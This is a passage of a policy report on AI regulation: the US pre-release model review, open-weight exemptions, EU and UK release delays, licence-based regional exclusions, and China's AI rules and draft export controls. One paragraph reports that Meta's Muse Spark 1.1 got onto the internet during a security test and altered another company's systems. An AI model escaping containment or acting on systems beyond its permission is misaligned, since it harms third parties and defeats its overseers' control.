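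Few details are therefore public. SmarterX, an AI training company, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had until 1 August to suggest edits to the draft, and that a review could last up to 30 days. Those three are the most likely participants, but no official list has been published. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by October a task force under Jay Clayton, a former head of the US securities regulator, was shaping the government's dealings with developers.

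Developers have strong reasons to take part. In June, two leading American models went offline worldwide for 18 days after the government sent Anthropic an export directive. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributes the shutdown to the government. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the new programme "voluntary in name only" because any company that refuses could face export controls or another intervention.

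The review reportedly leaves out open-weight models, both Chinese and American. MacCarthy partly credits a campaign led by Nvidia, which sells the chips that many of these models run on, and the Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in response to claims that Chinese laboratories had copied American models through distillation. The campaign opposed those restrictions, and the administration went further and exempted open weights from the review. Tech Brew suggests another motive, which could also be true, that the White House wants more American open-weight models to compete with the Chinese ones.

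### Should the review cover open weights?

The industry's case is mostly about competition. An August letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights widen opportunity and extend American leadership. It calls distillation a normal technique and asks the government to address unlawful copying with targeted rules instead of sweeping restrictions. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes a ban on Chinese models, comparing it to the heavy US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less innovation at home.

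These are better arguments against a ban than against a review. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but wants the government to assess their risks as it does those of hosted models. He cites Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. He sees no sense in exempting a later version from similar scrutiny just because Meta intends to publish the weights.

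The usual objection is that reviewing safeguards is pointless if users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safety features from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation, but this is rather weak because a developer that hosts its model can monitor its fine-tuning service and close accounts. A better reply is that reviewers can test an open model with its refusals already removed. If it then gives serious help with a biological weapon, the developer can still decide not to publish it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes basing the degree of openness on a rigorous risk assessment, and it finds that developers currently share no standard for deciding how open a model should be.

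American open models would still lose ground to Chinese ones if Meta and Amazon had to wait 30 days for a review and Moonshot did not. That delay is a third of the roughly three months by which the best open-weight model trailed the best hosted one in December. The US government could shorten the review or limit it to models near the frontier, but a voluntary request would not oblige Moonshot to submit K3's successor in advance.

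The exemption therefore matters most for American developers, because the government could examine their open-weight models before release. For Chinese models, officials can test the weights after publication, as AISI can. MacCarthy would go further and require models to pass a review before they could enter the American market, so the scheme would no longer be voluntary.

### Who has a reason to cooperate

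The UK's AISI offers developers skilled testing and a good relationship with a government whose approval they value. The US government offers much the same, along with an implied threat. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want government customers and freedom to sell abroad, so these incentives can be enough to persuade them to give outsiders access to an unreleased model. A regulator with legal powers might not have gained the same access as quickly.

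But a willing developer still controls how far it cooperates, and under a voluntary scheme the government's main response when it holds back is to ask again. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents or any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. Byrne complained to the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its work.

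A laboratory in Beijing has much less to gain from voluntary oversight. It doesn't need British or American approval to publish weights, and it has little prospect of selling to either government. AISI cannot punish it by withdrawing an invitation, because it never wanted one. The US government can make stronger threats, such as trade restrictions, but those rely on coercion rather than agreement.

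The UK also has a programme that does not depend on AI developers' cooperation. Narayan told Parliament that 18 departments had taken part in two pilots in which AI helped to find and deal with 1,352 security flaws in government code. Each repair protects equally against attackers using K3 and those using GPT, but does not protect systems that nobody has checked.

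## Withholding models and blocking regions to avoid the rules

British ministers fear that developers will withhold models from a country with strict laws, and developers have already done this in Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the British research group GovAI, covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%.

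Most of these cases seem to result from privacy law, and hardly any from rules on misuse. But a developer could use the same methods to avoid testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer can avoid some of the AI Act's duties by clearly excluding the EU market.

### Four ways to stay out of a region

The simplest way for a developer to avoid a region's rules is not to release the model there. In July 2024 Meta confirmed that it would release a version of Llama that handles images, audio and video as well as text, but not in the EU. A spokesperson blamed the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation (Irish Examiner, *Meta blames 'unpredictable' regulators*).

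A developer can also release a product late or with fewer features. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, reached Europe nine months after the United States. In April 2025 they were available in only eight EU member states. Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram took 18 months to reach Europe.

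The developer of a hosted model can geoblock the service. In January 2025, Europeans were trying to reach blocked tools that included OpenAI's video generator Sora, according to Fortune (2025). A company may restrict only some routes to a model. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, Europeans waited 71 days for the web app, but European software developers could use the API on the same day as American ones.

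The developer of an open-weight model can publish the files for everyone under a licence that gives no rights to people in a certain region, as Meta and Tencent have both done. Such a licence makes use in the region unauthorised, but it does not stop anyone there from running the model.

### The laws behind the delays

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases it found mainly to regulation. The most common problem was data-protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models for images, audio and live video faced more problems than text models. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

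Competition law matters more for Apple, which GovAI did not study. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Apple's European delays to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. It linked a delay at Meta to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and one at OpenAI to the AI Act. Observers rarely tie delays to AI rules, and the OpenAI delay came before the Act's duties for model developers applied. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act, or any law other than data protection law, had led a developer to withhold a model. Markeviciute (2026) warns in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the EU's current review of its copyright rules could cause future delays.

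Companies' explanations for withholding models are weak evidence, because blaming a law is also a way to lobby against it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that many European policymakers believe American companies delay products to undermine the new rules. The companies say they are being prudent.

GovAI found no publicly released model that reached the EU or UK late in the first five months of 2026. Several models, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, went only to selected organisations. Limiting who can use a model with strong hacking skills is a misuse safeguard, so those cases should not count as avoiding the rules. According to Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026), two models went offline in June after a US export directive, and Anthropic believed the US government had learned of a possible way around the safeguards on one of them,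 Fable 5. GovAI suggests that American national-security policy may now limit Europeans' access to models more than European regulation does.

However, GovAI's data leave out Chinese laboratories. They also stop in May, and the AI Office could not fine anyone until August. The researchers themselves caution that enforcement could create new barriers (Figueiredo, 2026).

A developer that expects no penalty has less reason to leave Europe, because it can stay in the market and ignore the rules. When the AI Office's enforcement powers began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* counted 20 missing summaries of training content, which the Act had required for new models for a year.

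### Meta's limits on Llama

Meta carried out its 2024 decision mainly through licence terms. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes the Llama 3.2 clause, which withholds the rights to the multimodal models (those that handle more than text) from individuals who live in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Meta also blocked downloads from the EU on the models' Hugging Face pages. It included the clause again in its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* makes binding on everyone who uses the Llama 4 files.

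The Dutch news site IO+ attributed the Llama 4 restriction to the AI Act's transparency and compliance requirements. Privacy law seems a better explanation, because Meta kept releasing text-only models in Europe. When the user ptrdvn asked in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* whether the clause covered Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's team replied that it handled only text. Meta had also let Europeans use Llama 3.1 405B, a text model whose training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. A company trying to avoid the Act's safety duties would have withheld that model first. Meta instead withheld much smaller models that could interpret photographs, which fits GovAI's finding about images and personal data.

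The restriction also has a large exception. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that a company based outside the EU may build a product on a multimodal Llama model and sell it to Europeans, and may have staff in its European offices work on it. The clause therefore puts European companies at a disadvantage without keeping the model out of Europe. A company in Boston may build on Llama 4 and sell the product in Lyon, while a start-up in Lyon may not build on the model.

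### Tencent's excluded territory

Tencent's (2025) licence for its image generator HunyuanImage 3.0, issued in September 2025, goes much further. It covers the whole world except the EU, the UK and South Korea, where nobody may use, copy, change or distribute the model, or even display its output. The ban also applies to hosted services and to other models trained to imitate Hunyuan. Tencent (2025) had used the same exclusion in January for a model that generates 3D objects.

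| | Llama 4 multimodal models | HunyuanImage 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the exclusion | People who live in the EU and companies based there | All use in the EU, the UK and South Korea |
| Can a company based elsewhere sell a product built on the model in the EU? | Yes | No |
| Can Europeans use such a product? | Yes | No |
| Reason given | Unpredictable regulation, in 2024 | None in the licence |

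The ban on output may be a response to the AI Act, which can cover a finished AI system outside Europe if people use its output in the EU. But the choice of countries suggests that safety rules were not Tencent's main concern. The UK has no law on frontier models and South Korea's AI law took effect only in January 2026, though both, like the EU, have strict data-protection laws.

Tencent has since dropped geographical restrictions from its Hy3 language model. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reports that they applied to the preview launched in late April 2026 but not to the full release, which Willison (2026), in *tencent/Hy3*, dates to 6 July. Tencent now offers the model worldwide under the Apache 2.0 licence.

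Tencent thus opened Hy3 to Europeans four weeks before the AI Office could start fining developers. It probably took little legal risk. Hy3 uses 21 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual approximation its main training run would have crossed 10^25 FLOP only with this many tokens:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 21 × 10^9) ≈ 79 trillion

That is more than twice the largest amount assumed earlier for Kimi K3. Hy3 is therefore probably below the systemic-risk threshold, and its new licence meets the Act's open-source test. Tencent would need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, but would not have to test for misuse. For a model of this size, an open licence avoids almost as many duties as excluding European users would, and it lets Tencent keep those users.

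Those users can be valuable. Tencent says Hy3 received more than 68 times as many API calls as its predecessor and topped OpenRouter's usage ranking within a week. Some of that success must be due to price, since Willison notes Hy3 was free on OpenRouter until 21 July.

### Who becomes responsible for an excluded model

When a company brings a product containing another developer's model into Europe, the European Commission normally treats the original developer as the model's provider. But if that developer has excluded "in a clear and unequivocal way" both the model's distribution and use in the EU and its inclusion in products meant for the EU, the company that sells the product there becomes the provider.

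Tencent's 2025 licence appears to meet this standard, but Meta's terms do not. Meta expressly allows companies outside the EU to sell products built on its multimodal models to Europeans, so Meta would probably remain the provider of any Llama model that reached Europe this way.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights under terms like Tencent's. A software company in Toronto builds the model into an assistant for insurance staff and sells it to an insurer in Rotterdam. Under the Commission's guidelines, the Toronto company is the provider of a model with systemic risk, even though it did not train the model. It can meet some of a provider's duties much better than others.

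| Duty | What the Toronto company could do |
|---|---|
| Write technical documentation | Describe the design from the published files, but not how the laboratory trained the model |
| Summarise the training content and have a copyright policy | Very little, unless the laboratory has disclosed its data |
| Notify the Commission | Yes, if it can estimate the training compute |
| Run adversarial tests | Yes, with enough hardware and expertise |
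| Reduce systemic risks | Only in its own product |
| Track serious incidents | Only among its own customers, apart from what it hears in the news |
| Protect the weights from theft | Pointless, since anyone can download them |

The company can realistically test the model because it, like the AI Office, can download the weights. An insurance-software company is unlikely to employ experts on pathogens, but it could pay a specialist firm to run the tests. If they showed a risk of misuse, the company could filter requests, watch for suspicious use or choose another model.

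The company's safeguards would not affect anyone who downloads the original weights. Insurance staff in Rotterdam are unlikely to ask for help with a biological weapon, so the company would be adding safeguards where they matter least. Only the laboratory could have withheld the weights, but it has no duties under this reading.

The rule is also uneven in how it treats companies that build on other people's models. If a company retrains a model so heavily that it becomes the provider of the modified version, the Commission limits its documentation duties to the changes it made. The passage on excluded models has no such limit. The Toronto company could therefore have more documentation duties for a model it didn't change than for one it had heavily retrained.

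The company would also have broken the laboratory's licence by selling to Rotterdam. A careful company would choose a different model, so the rule will mostly apply to companies that didn't read the terms or didn't care about them. If the laboratory sold the company special permission to serve Europe, the exclusion would no longer be unequivocal, and the duties should return to the laboratory.

The rule has some effect. The AI Office can deal more easily with a company in Toronto than with one in Beijing, and the Toronto company has a European customer it wants to keep. The rule should also discourage businesses from bringing excluded models into Europe, because they could become responsible for somebody else's frontier model.

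The guidelines do not settle what happens if the insurer in Rotterdam downloads the weights itself. The Commission wrote the exclusion rule for models that first go to a company outside the EU, but uploading a model to a public repository can also put it on the EU market. If Hugging Face delivers the files to a Dutch address, the AI Office could argue that the laboratory has supplied the EU market, whatever the licence terms. The laboratory could answer that it had expressly refused to do so.

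### How people get around an exclusion

A virtual private network (VPN) gets around a simple geoblock by sending a user's traffic through a computer in another country. Fortune reported that online guides to reaching Sora this way were spreading among Europeans. A developer can make this harder by asking for a local phone number or payment card. Resellers, which buy access in a permitted country and pass on requests from elsewhere, are harder to stop because the developer sees only the reseller's account.

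People who get around a geoblock still use the developer's own service, with its safeguards. Someone in Berlin who reaches a hosted American model through a VPN is subject to the same refusals and monitoring as someone in Chicago, and the developer can still close the account. Evading the block therefore weakens the regional restriction much more than the protection against misuse.

An open-weight model has no such protection. Meta's download block covered its own pages on Hugging Face, but someone in a permitted country could upload the files again under another name. Once the files were on a computer in Europe, only the licence would restrict their use.

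Licence terms influence companies with lawyers, but many individuals never read them. In a discussion on Tencent's Hugging Face page for Hy3, a European user thanked the company for removing the "EU license blocks," and another asked what the old terms had been. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* entry links to the weights of Hunyuan-7B, which Tencent published under its community licence, so a European can find the files without ever seeing that the licence excludes the EU.

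Tencent also has little reason to enforce these terms. Its 2025 licence requires all disputes to be heard in Hong Kong courts, so the company would have to sue a European user there over a model it gives away. Someone planning a cyberattack would not worry about such a lawsuit, and if they ignore the licence's ban on making malware, they will ignore its geographic restriction too.

### When European use is foreseeable

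People in Europe will use any popular open-weight model, and its developer knows this. It may seem wrong to let a developer escape the AI Act with one sentence in a licence, especially if the developer still allows downloads from European IP addresses and benefits from the popularity that European users bring.

But a test based only on foreseeable use would make exclusion impossible for anyone who publishes weights. A university spin-off in Brazil could owe duties to the AI Office because someone in Vienna had downloaded its model. EU law often avoids this result by covering only businesses that target Europeans. In 2010 the Court of Justice held that a trader is not directing its business to a member state merely because its website is accessible there. Courts look for other signs, such as the languages and currencies on offer. EU product law applies a similar test to goods sold online.

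A fairer test would look at what the developer controls. It could require a developer that claims to exclude the EU to block European addresses on its official download pages, refuse European customers on its own API and act when it learns that a European business is using the model. Meta's download block shows that the first step is practical. A licence that excludes the EU would not be enough without such measures, but the developer would not be responsible for people who use VPNs or for copies that strangers upload.

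This test would stop a laboratory from claiming to exclude Europe while seeking customers there. It would do much less to prevent misuse, because a laboratory could pass it by blocking downloads in Europe, and would then have no obligations for a model that Europeans could still get through unofficial copies.

### Whether exclusion makes Europeans safer

An effective exclusion does reduce some local risks. If European hospitals and banks don't build on a poorly tested model, its hidden flaws cannot disrupt their services. Fewer people will come across it by accident, and a casual misuser may give up trying to get access.

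Blocking a region does almost nothing to protect people there from an attacker abroad, and a model can harm outsiders even if its developer has not released it. Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that a research model it used only internally played the largest confirmed role in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

Europeans who would have used the model legitimately lose out, including those who defend computer systems. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The shutdown in June directly accounts for only 18 days of that delay, and there is no public evidence that the AI Act caused the rest. Still, open-weight models trail public hosted ones by about as long, so by the time a defender gets a hosted model, an attacker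 may have one of similar strength without safeguards. Attackers probably had to wait longer for a match to Mythos 5, because it was more capable than the public models.

Businesses report larger effects than GovAI's 11% suggests. In a survey by ACT, a technology industry group, six in ten small technology companies in the EU and UK said they faced delayed access to frontier models. Both results can be right, because one late release from a popular developer affects thousands of companies. However, ACT's members have an interest in lighter regulation. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports that a third of small European developers had removed or downgraded features, mostly because of data handling and safety checks, while 60% had made no such changes.

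The worst outcome for Europe would be if careful developers left while careless developers' model weights stayed in circulation. Legal pressure could cause this because it removes hosted models more effectively than downloadable ones. This has not happened on a large scale, but the risk is a reason to judge a safeguard law partly by which models remain available after it takes effect.

### Exported standards

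Supporters of strict European rules hope that companies will follow them worldwide rather than withdraw from Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread when companies find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than a separate one for Europe. The effect depends especially on the European market being too valuable to leave and the product being hard to split into a European version and another for everyone else.

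For hosted frontier models, both conditions partly hold. OpenAI and Google earn a lot of money in Europe. They also train each major model once and test it before release, so if EU law makes those tests more thorough, users in Canada and Kenya benefit too. Monitoring and access limits are easier to vary by country. A company could, for example, keep more detailed logs only for European accounts.

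Privacy law gives the clearest precedent. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies worldwide still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, but that the AI Act had left "only faint traces" there. Only the French company Mistral referred to the Act explicitly. This is limited evidence that the Act has had no effect, because companies would describe their tests for cyberattacks in a safety framework, not a privacy policy, and because the Act's duties for models were only a few months old.

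There are some signs of convergence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments are settling on broadly similar rules for frontier developers but disagree about definitions and scope. It attributes the common ground to governments and companies influencing each other, so the EU is not solely responsible for it. CFG, a European think tank, wants the EU to promote its code of practice as a global baseline, since the largest American developers have already signed it. CEPS (2026), another think tank, says that open-weight developers may gradually adopt more responsible release practices to protect their reputations and market access, and that Europe could use its trade leverage to encourage this.

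Tencent's experience with Hy3 is a small test of that idea. Tencent dropped the exclusion after European users complained, so the European market was attractive enough to bring a Chinese developer back. But market access can spread a safety standard only if developers have to meet the standard to get in, and Tencent needed just a new licence. It probably did not have to run any of the misuse tests that supporters hope Europe will export.

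## The rules Chinese developers face at home

Moonshot can't ignore Chinese regulators, because its offices, staff and bank accounts are in China. By contrast, it may have no obligations under California law for Kimi K3, and it could ignore a letter from the EU. Chinese regulators therefore have practical power over Chinese laboratories that the EU's AI Office lacks, and they had binding rules on AI services before the EU did.

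Chinese developers outside the Western rules are still regulated at home. But China's rules mainly protect people in China, and their drafters worried more about political speech, fraud and privacy than about the hacking of foreign hospitals.

### What a chatbot needs before launch

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the public in China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. Providers are responsible for what their services produce. They must use lawful training data and protect users' personal information, and their services must not generate material that calls for the overthrow of the socialist system, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads harmful falsehoods.

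A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means nearly every public chatbot, also needs a security assessment and registration before it launches. The developer tests its model and sends the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials then run their own tests. By the end of March 2025, they had registered 346 services. Companies that only build on a registered model go through a simpler procedure.

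A technical standard from 2024, which became a national standard in 2025, describes the assessment. It is formally a recommendation, but officials use it to judge applications. Developers may not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, as CoinGeek reported. The 2024 version also requires at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. Another 500 questions, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, are ones the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second limit prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything.

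China's rules are stricter in form than anything in the Western frontier laws. China sets a pass mark and requires developers to get the regulator's approval before launch, whereas California lets each developer write its own safety framework and then requires the developer to follow it.

Labelling rules followed on 1 September 2025, requiring providers to mark AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. Users must also declare AI-generated content when they publish it online and may not remove the labels, according to Mondaq's guide for European companies.

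### What 2026 added

An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 requires the state to support AI while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article sets no detailed duties for companies, though it gives later rules a basis in statute. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft of a general AI law.

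In April the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures on ethics reviews of AI research and development. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the system they build on makes institutions mainly responsible for reviewing their own work. The measures could matter for published weights because they cover development, which happens in China even if all the users are elsewhere. But a laboratory's review of its own release is a weak check.

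More rules came in July, covering ethics, AI agents and human-like AI. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao sees them as a move from broad principles to detailed, risk-based regulation. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that some major platforms soon suspended their human-like roleplay features while they reviewed the new requirements. No Chinese laboratory is known to have withdrawn a feature because of the AI Act's rules on misuse.

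None of these measures is a law specific to frontier AI. No binding Chinese rule in force appears to require developers to test, before publishing a model's weights, whether the model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Where the rules stop

The 2023 measures, like China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media such as deepfakes, apply only to services provided inside China. They explicitly exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. MiniMax, for example, runs one companion app, Xingye, for Chinese users and another, Talkie, for foreigners. The measures cover Xingye but apparently not Talkie.

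| Rule | Public services in China | Services for users abroad | Weights published for the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, including registration and security assessment (2023) | Yes | No | No, but anyone who uses the weights to run a public service in China is covered |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Yes | No | No |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (2026) | Policy only | Policy only | Policy only |
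| Ethics review measures (April 2026) | If the development work raises ethical risks | Possibly, for work done in China | Possibly, for work done in China |
| Rules on human-like AI (July 2026) | Yes | Apparently not | No |
| Draft export controls (October 2026) | No | Not if users reach the model through an API, app or website | Yes, above certain limits, but with an automatic licence |

The domestic rules still influence what foreigners download. Moonshot and DeepSeek run chatbots for the Chinese public, so they have to train models that can pass the assessment. The 2024 standard also calls for companies that build on someone else's model to use a registered one, which gives open-weight developers another reason to register. Downloaded weights include the refusals a model learned for the assessment, but not the company's keyword filters. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy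 at Stanford, observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Chinese models come with some political discipline built into the weights. Someone abroad who downloads K3 might therefore find it reluctant to discuss Chinese politics. Moonshot's own choices determine whether it is equally reluctant to discuss pathogens.

### Different fears, with some overlap

Information control was a central goal of China's first three sets of AI rules, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). A later Carnegie study (2024) traced the rules on algorithms and synthetic media to the Communist Party's long-standing worries about what people create and share online. The security standard shows the same priorities in its list of 31 risks, which covers political content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights such as privacy. The Western frontier laws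 largely omit those subjects and focus on weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control.

China's rules also include some misuse safeguards. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that finds someone using its service to break the law must warn the user, restrict or close the account, keep records and tell the authorities. These duties apply to hacking as well as to political dissent. The ban on content that promotes terrorism could cover some requests for help with weapons. According to Mondaq's guide, the labelling duties also largely match the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act.

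The 2024 standard told developers to watch for frontier risks, both from AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself and from people using models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test or pass mark for any of these risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a standards committee under the internet regulator published in September 2025, discusses the loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about weapons at greater length. Conventus Law lists it among China's increasingly dense rules on AI and data, but it is guidance, and developers can't be fined for ignoring it.

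Some experts doubt that even the binding rules protect people much. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the generative AI measures offer the Chinese public little protection, and that such laws mainly help the industry by giving it information and coordinating it. The suspension of roleplay features suggests that the newer rules have more effect, and shows how quickly Chinese companies change a product when Beijing cares about the subject.

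### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers made voluntary commitments that come much closer to Western frontier rules. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses severe risks and which ones it would find intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below its own limits. This promise can cover published weights because it does not depend on where the users are.

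Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories. MLex (2025) reported that the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent were not signatories.

More Chinese companies signed a domestic version of the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, accepted AI safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a trade body with close links to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open and support research on frontier risks. These are sensible steps, but the companies made no promise like the one in Seoul to hold a model back.

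The organisers in Seoul expected developers to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By the end of that year about a dozen developers had done so, but none was a Chinese company, and there is no clear public sign that Z.ai or MiniMax has published one since. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, did publish a framework in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and loss of control, so the expertise exists in China. The Chinese companies with the most popular models have not made comparable public promises about when they would stop.

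### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed rules that would apply directly to model weights leaving the country. The proposal would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The AI entries concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

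According to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), the draft would restrict large models if they used more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, have more than 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the world's ten most capable. It would also restrict models of any size trained on what China calls "important data", and ban exports of those trained on its more sensitive "core data".

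A new model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the draft's size limit of 2 trillion. K3 probably falls below the draft's compute limit, though, which is the same as in the US state laws. Moonshot could build a successor with fewer than 2 trillion parameters, but the draft would still cover it if it ranked among the ten most capable models.

China's Ministry of Commerce describes an export as a transfer of restricted technology out of China. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* how this applies to the ways a company can take a restricted model abroad.

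| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign users through an API, app or website | Not an export |
| Provides a light version that runs on a user's device | Not an export |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, can get an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's computers | Export, needs an ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights as open source | Export, gets an automatic licence |
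| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

Automatic licensing roughly means that a company reports the export and can then go ahead. This arrangement is partly backwards for preventing misuse, because a laboratory would need an ordinary licence to install its best model at one bank in Singapore, where it knows the customer, but only an automatic licence to release the same weights to everybody. Not requiring a licence for API access makes more sense, because the developer keeps control of the model.

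Preventing misuse is nevertheless one of the draft's stated aims. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. A ministry spokesperson said that such malware tools could be used against critical infrastructure and would endanger humanity's common security if non-state or malicious groups obtained them. The spokesperson also mentioned keeping AI under human control. The ministry's examples concern cyberattacks, and it did not present the AI entries as a defence against biological weapons, although some of the draft's biomedical entries involve disease-causing microbes.

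The ministry probably intends the malware entry to cover only systems built to write malicious code. If officials read it more broadly, it might ban the export of almost any strong coding model, because a general-purpose model that no longer refuses harmful requests can also write such code. That would make little sense given the lenient treatment of open source.

The draft also has a commercial side. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes the aim of preventing core technologies from flowing out, and the list includes chip designs that have nothing to do with misuse. China had already used the catalogue for commercial purposes in July 2025, when it restricted exports of battery manufacturing technology. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* describes that restriction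 as a sign of confidence that China leads the world in the field.

Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries appear not to have issued a final catalogue by early December. Since 16 October, however, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before they export any technology on the draft list. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. MiniMax's registration covers some of its recent and forthcoming models, for both open release and licensing abroad, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI"出海"信心* (2026). There is no public evidence that officials tested any of those models for dangerous capabilities first.

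### Why Beijing has allowed open weights

Webster, writing two months before the draft appeared, notes that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights at any time. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently found the risk acceptable. He warns against treating President Xi Jinping's praise of open source in July as a final decision, because the same speech called for security and better measures against loss of control.

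Besides winning foreign users for China, open models help its start-ups attract investors and staff, and they may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. A laboratory short of advanced chips has trouble serving millions of users while it trains its next model, and publishing weights lets other companies serve some of those users. Cheap open models also undercut American rivals' prices, which may appeal to officials who resent US chip controls.

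Webster thinks the Party is unlikely to act once dissidents can use open models against it, though many foreigners expect it to. People in China go online through layers of identity checks and surveillance, so anyone who used a model to reach a large audience could probably be traced. Running the strongest models at full capacity can also take millions of dollars of hardware.

Webster considers cyberattacks a more plausible trigger for action by Beijing. A US–UK government analysis found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (a later section covers such tests). A Chinese model as strong at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's own systems, and if criminals used one to cause a disaster abroad, China might face recriminations like those over Covid. But Chinese officials already assume that the United States can get into their networks, and other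 attackers need skill and computing power as well as a model. Webster would expect Beijing to act only if a release gave a model to a hostile group that already had the skill and computing power to use it.

An experiment in which a model helped to create a new pathogen could also alarm Chinese leaders. Even then, they might order developers to remove dangerous material from training data or train stronger refusals before banning open release. Removing the material would be the more effective safeguard for downloaded weights, because users would find it harder to undo than refusal training.

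Webster's last reason is that Chinese laboratories trail American ones, by roughly six months on the estimate he cites, so Americans will probably encounter any new kind of danger first and Beijing will have time to block the next Chinese release. This argument has weakened, since the gap was only about three months by December on Raschka's measure. Also, if officials wait for an American accident, a Chinese model with much the same ability may already be on thousands of computers by then.

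Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations told Webster that a major incident could well lead Beijing to stop the most advanced open releases, though not necessarily all of them. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, from July, reported that officials had been meeting companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu since June, and that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. It did not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but it advised against taking future releases for granted.

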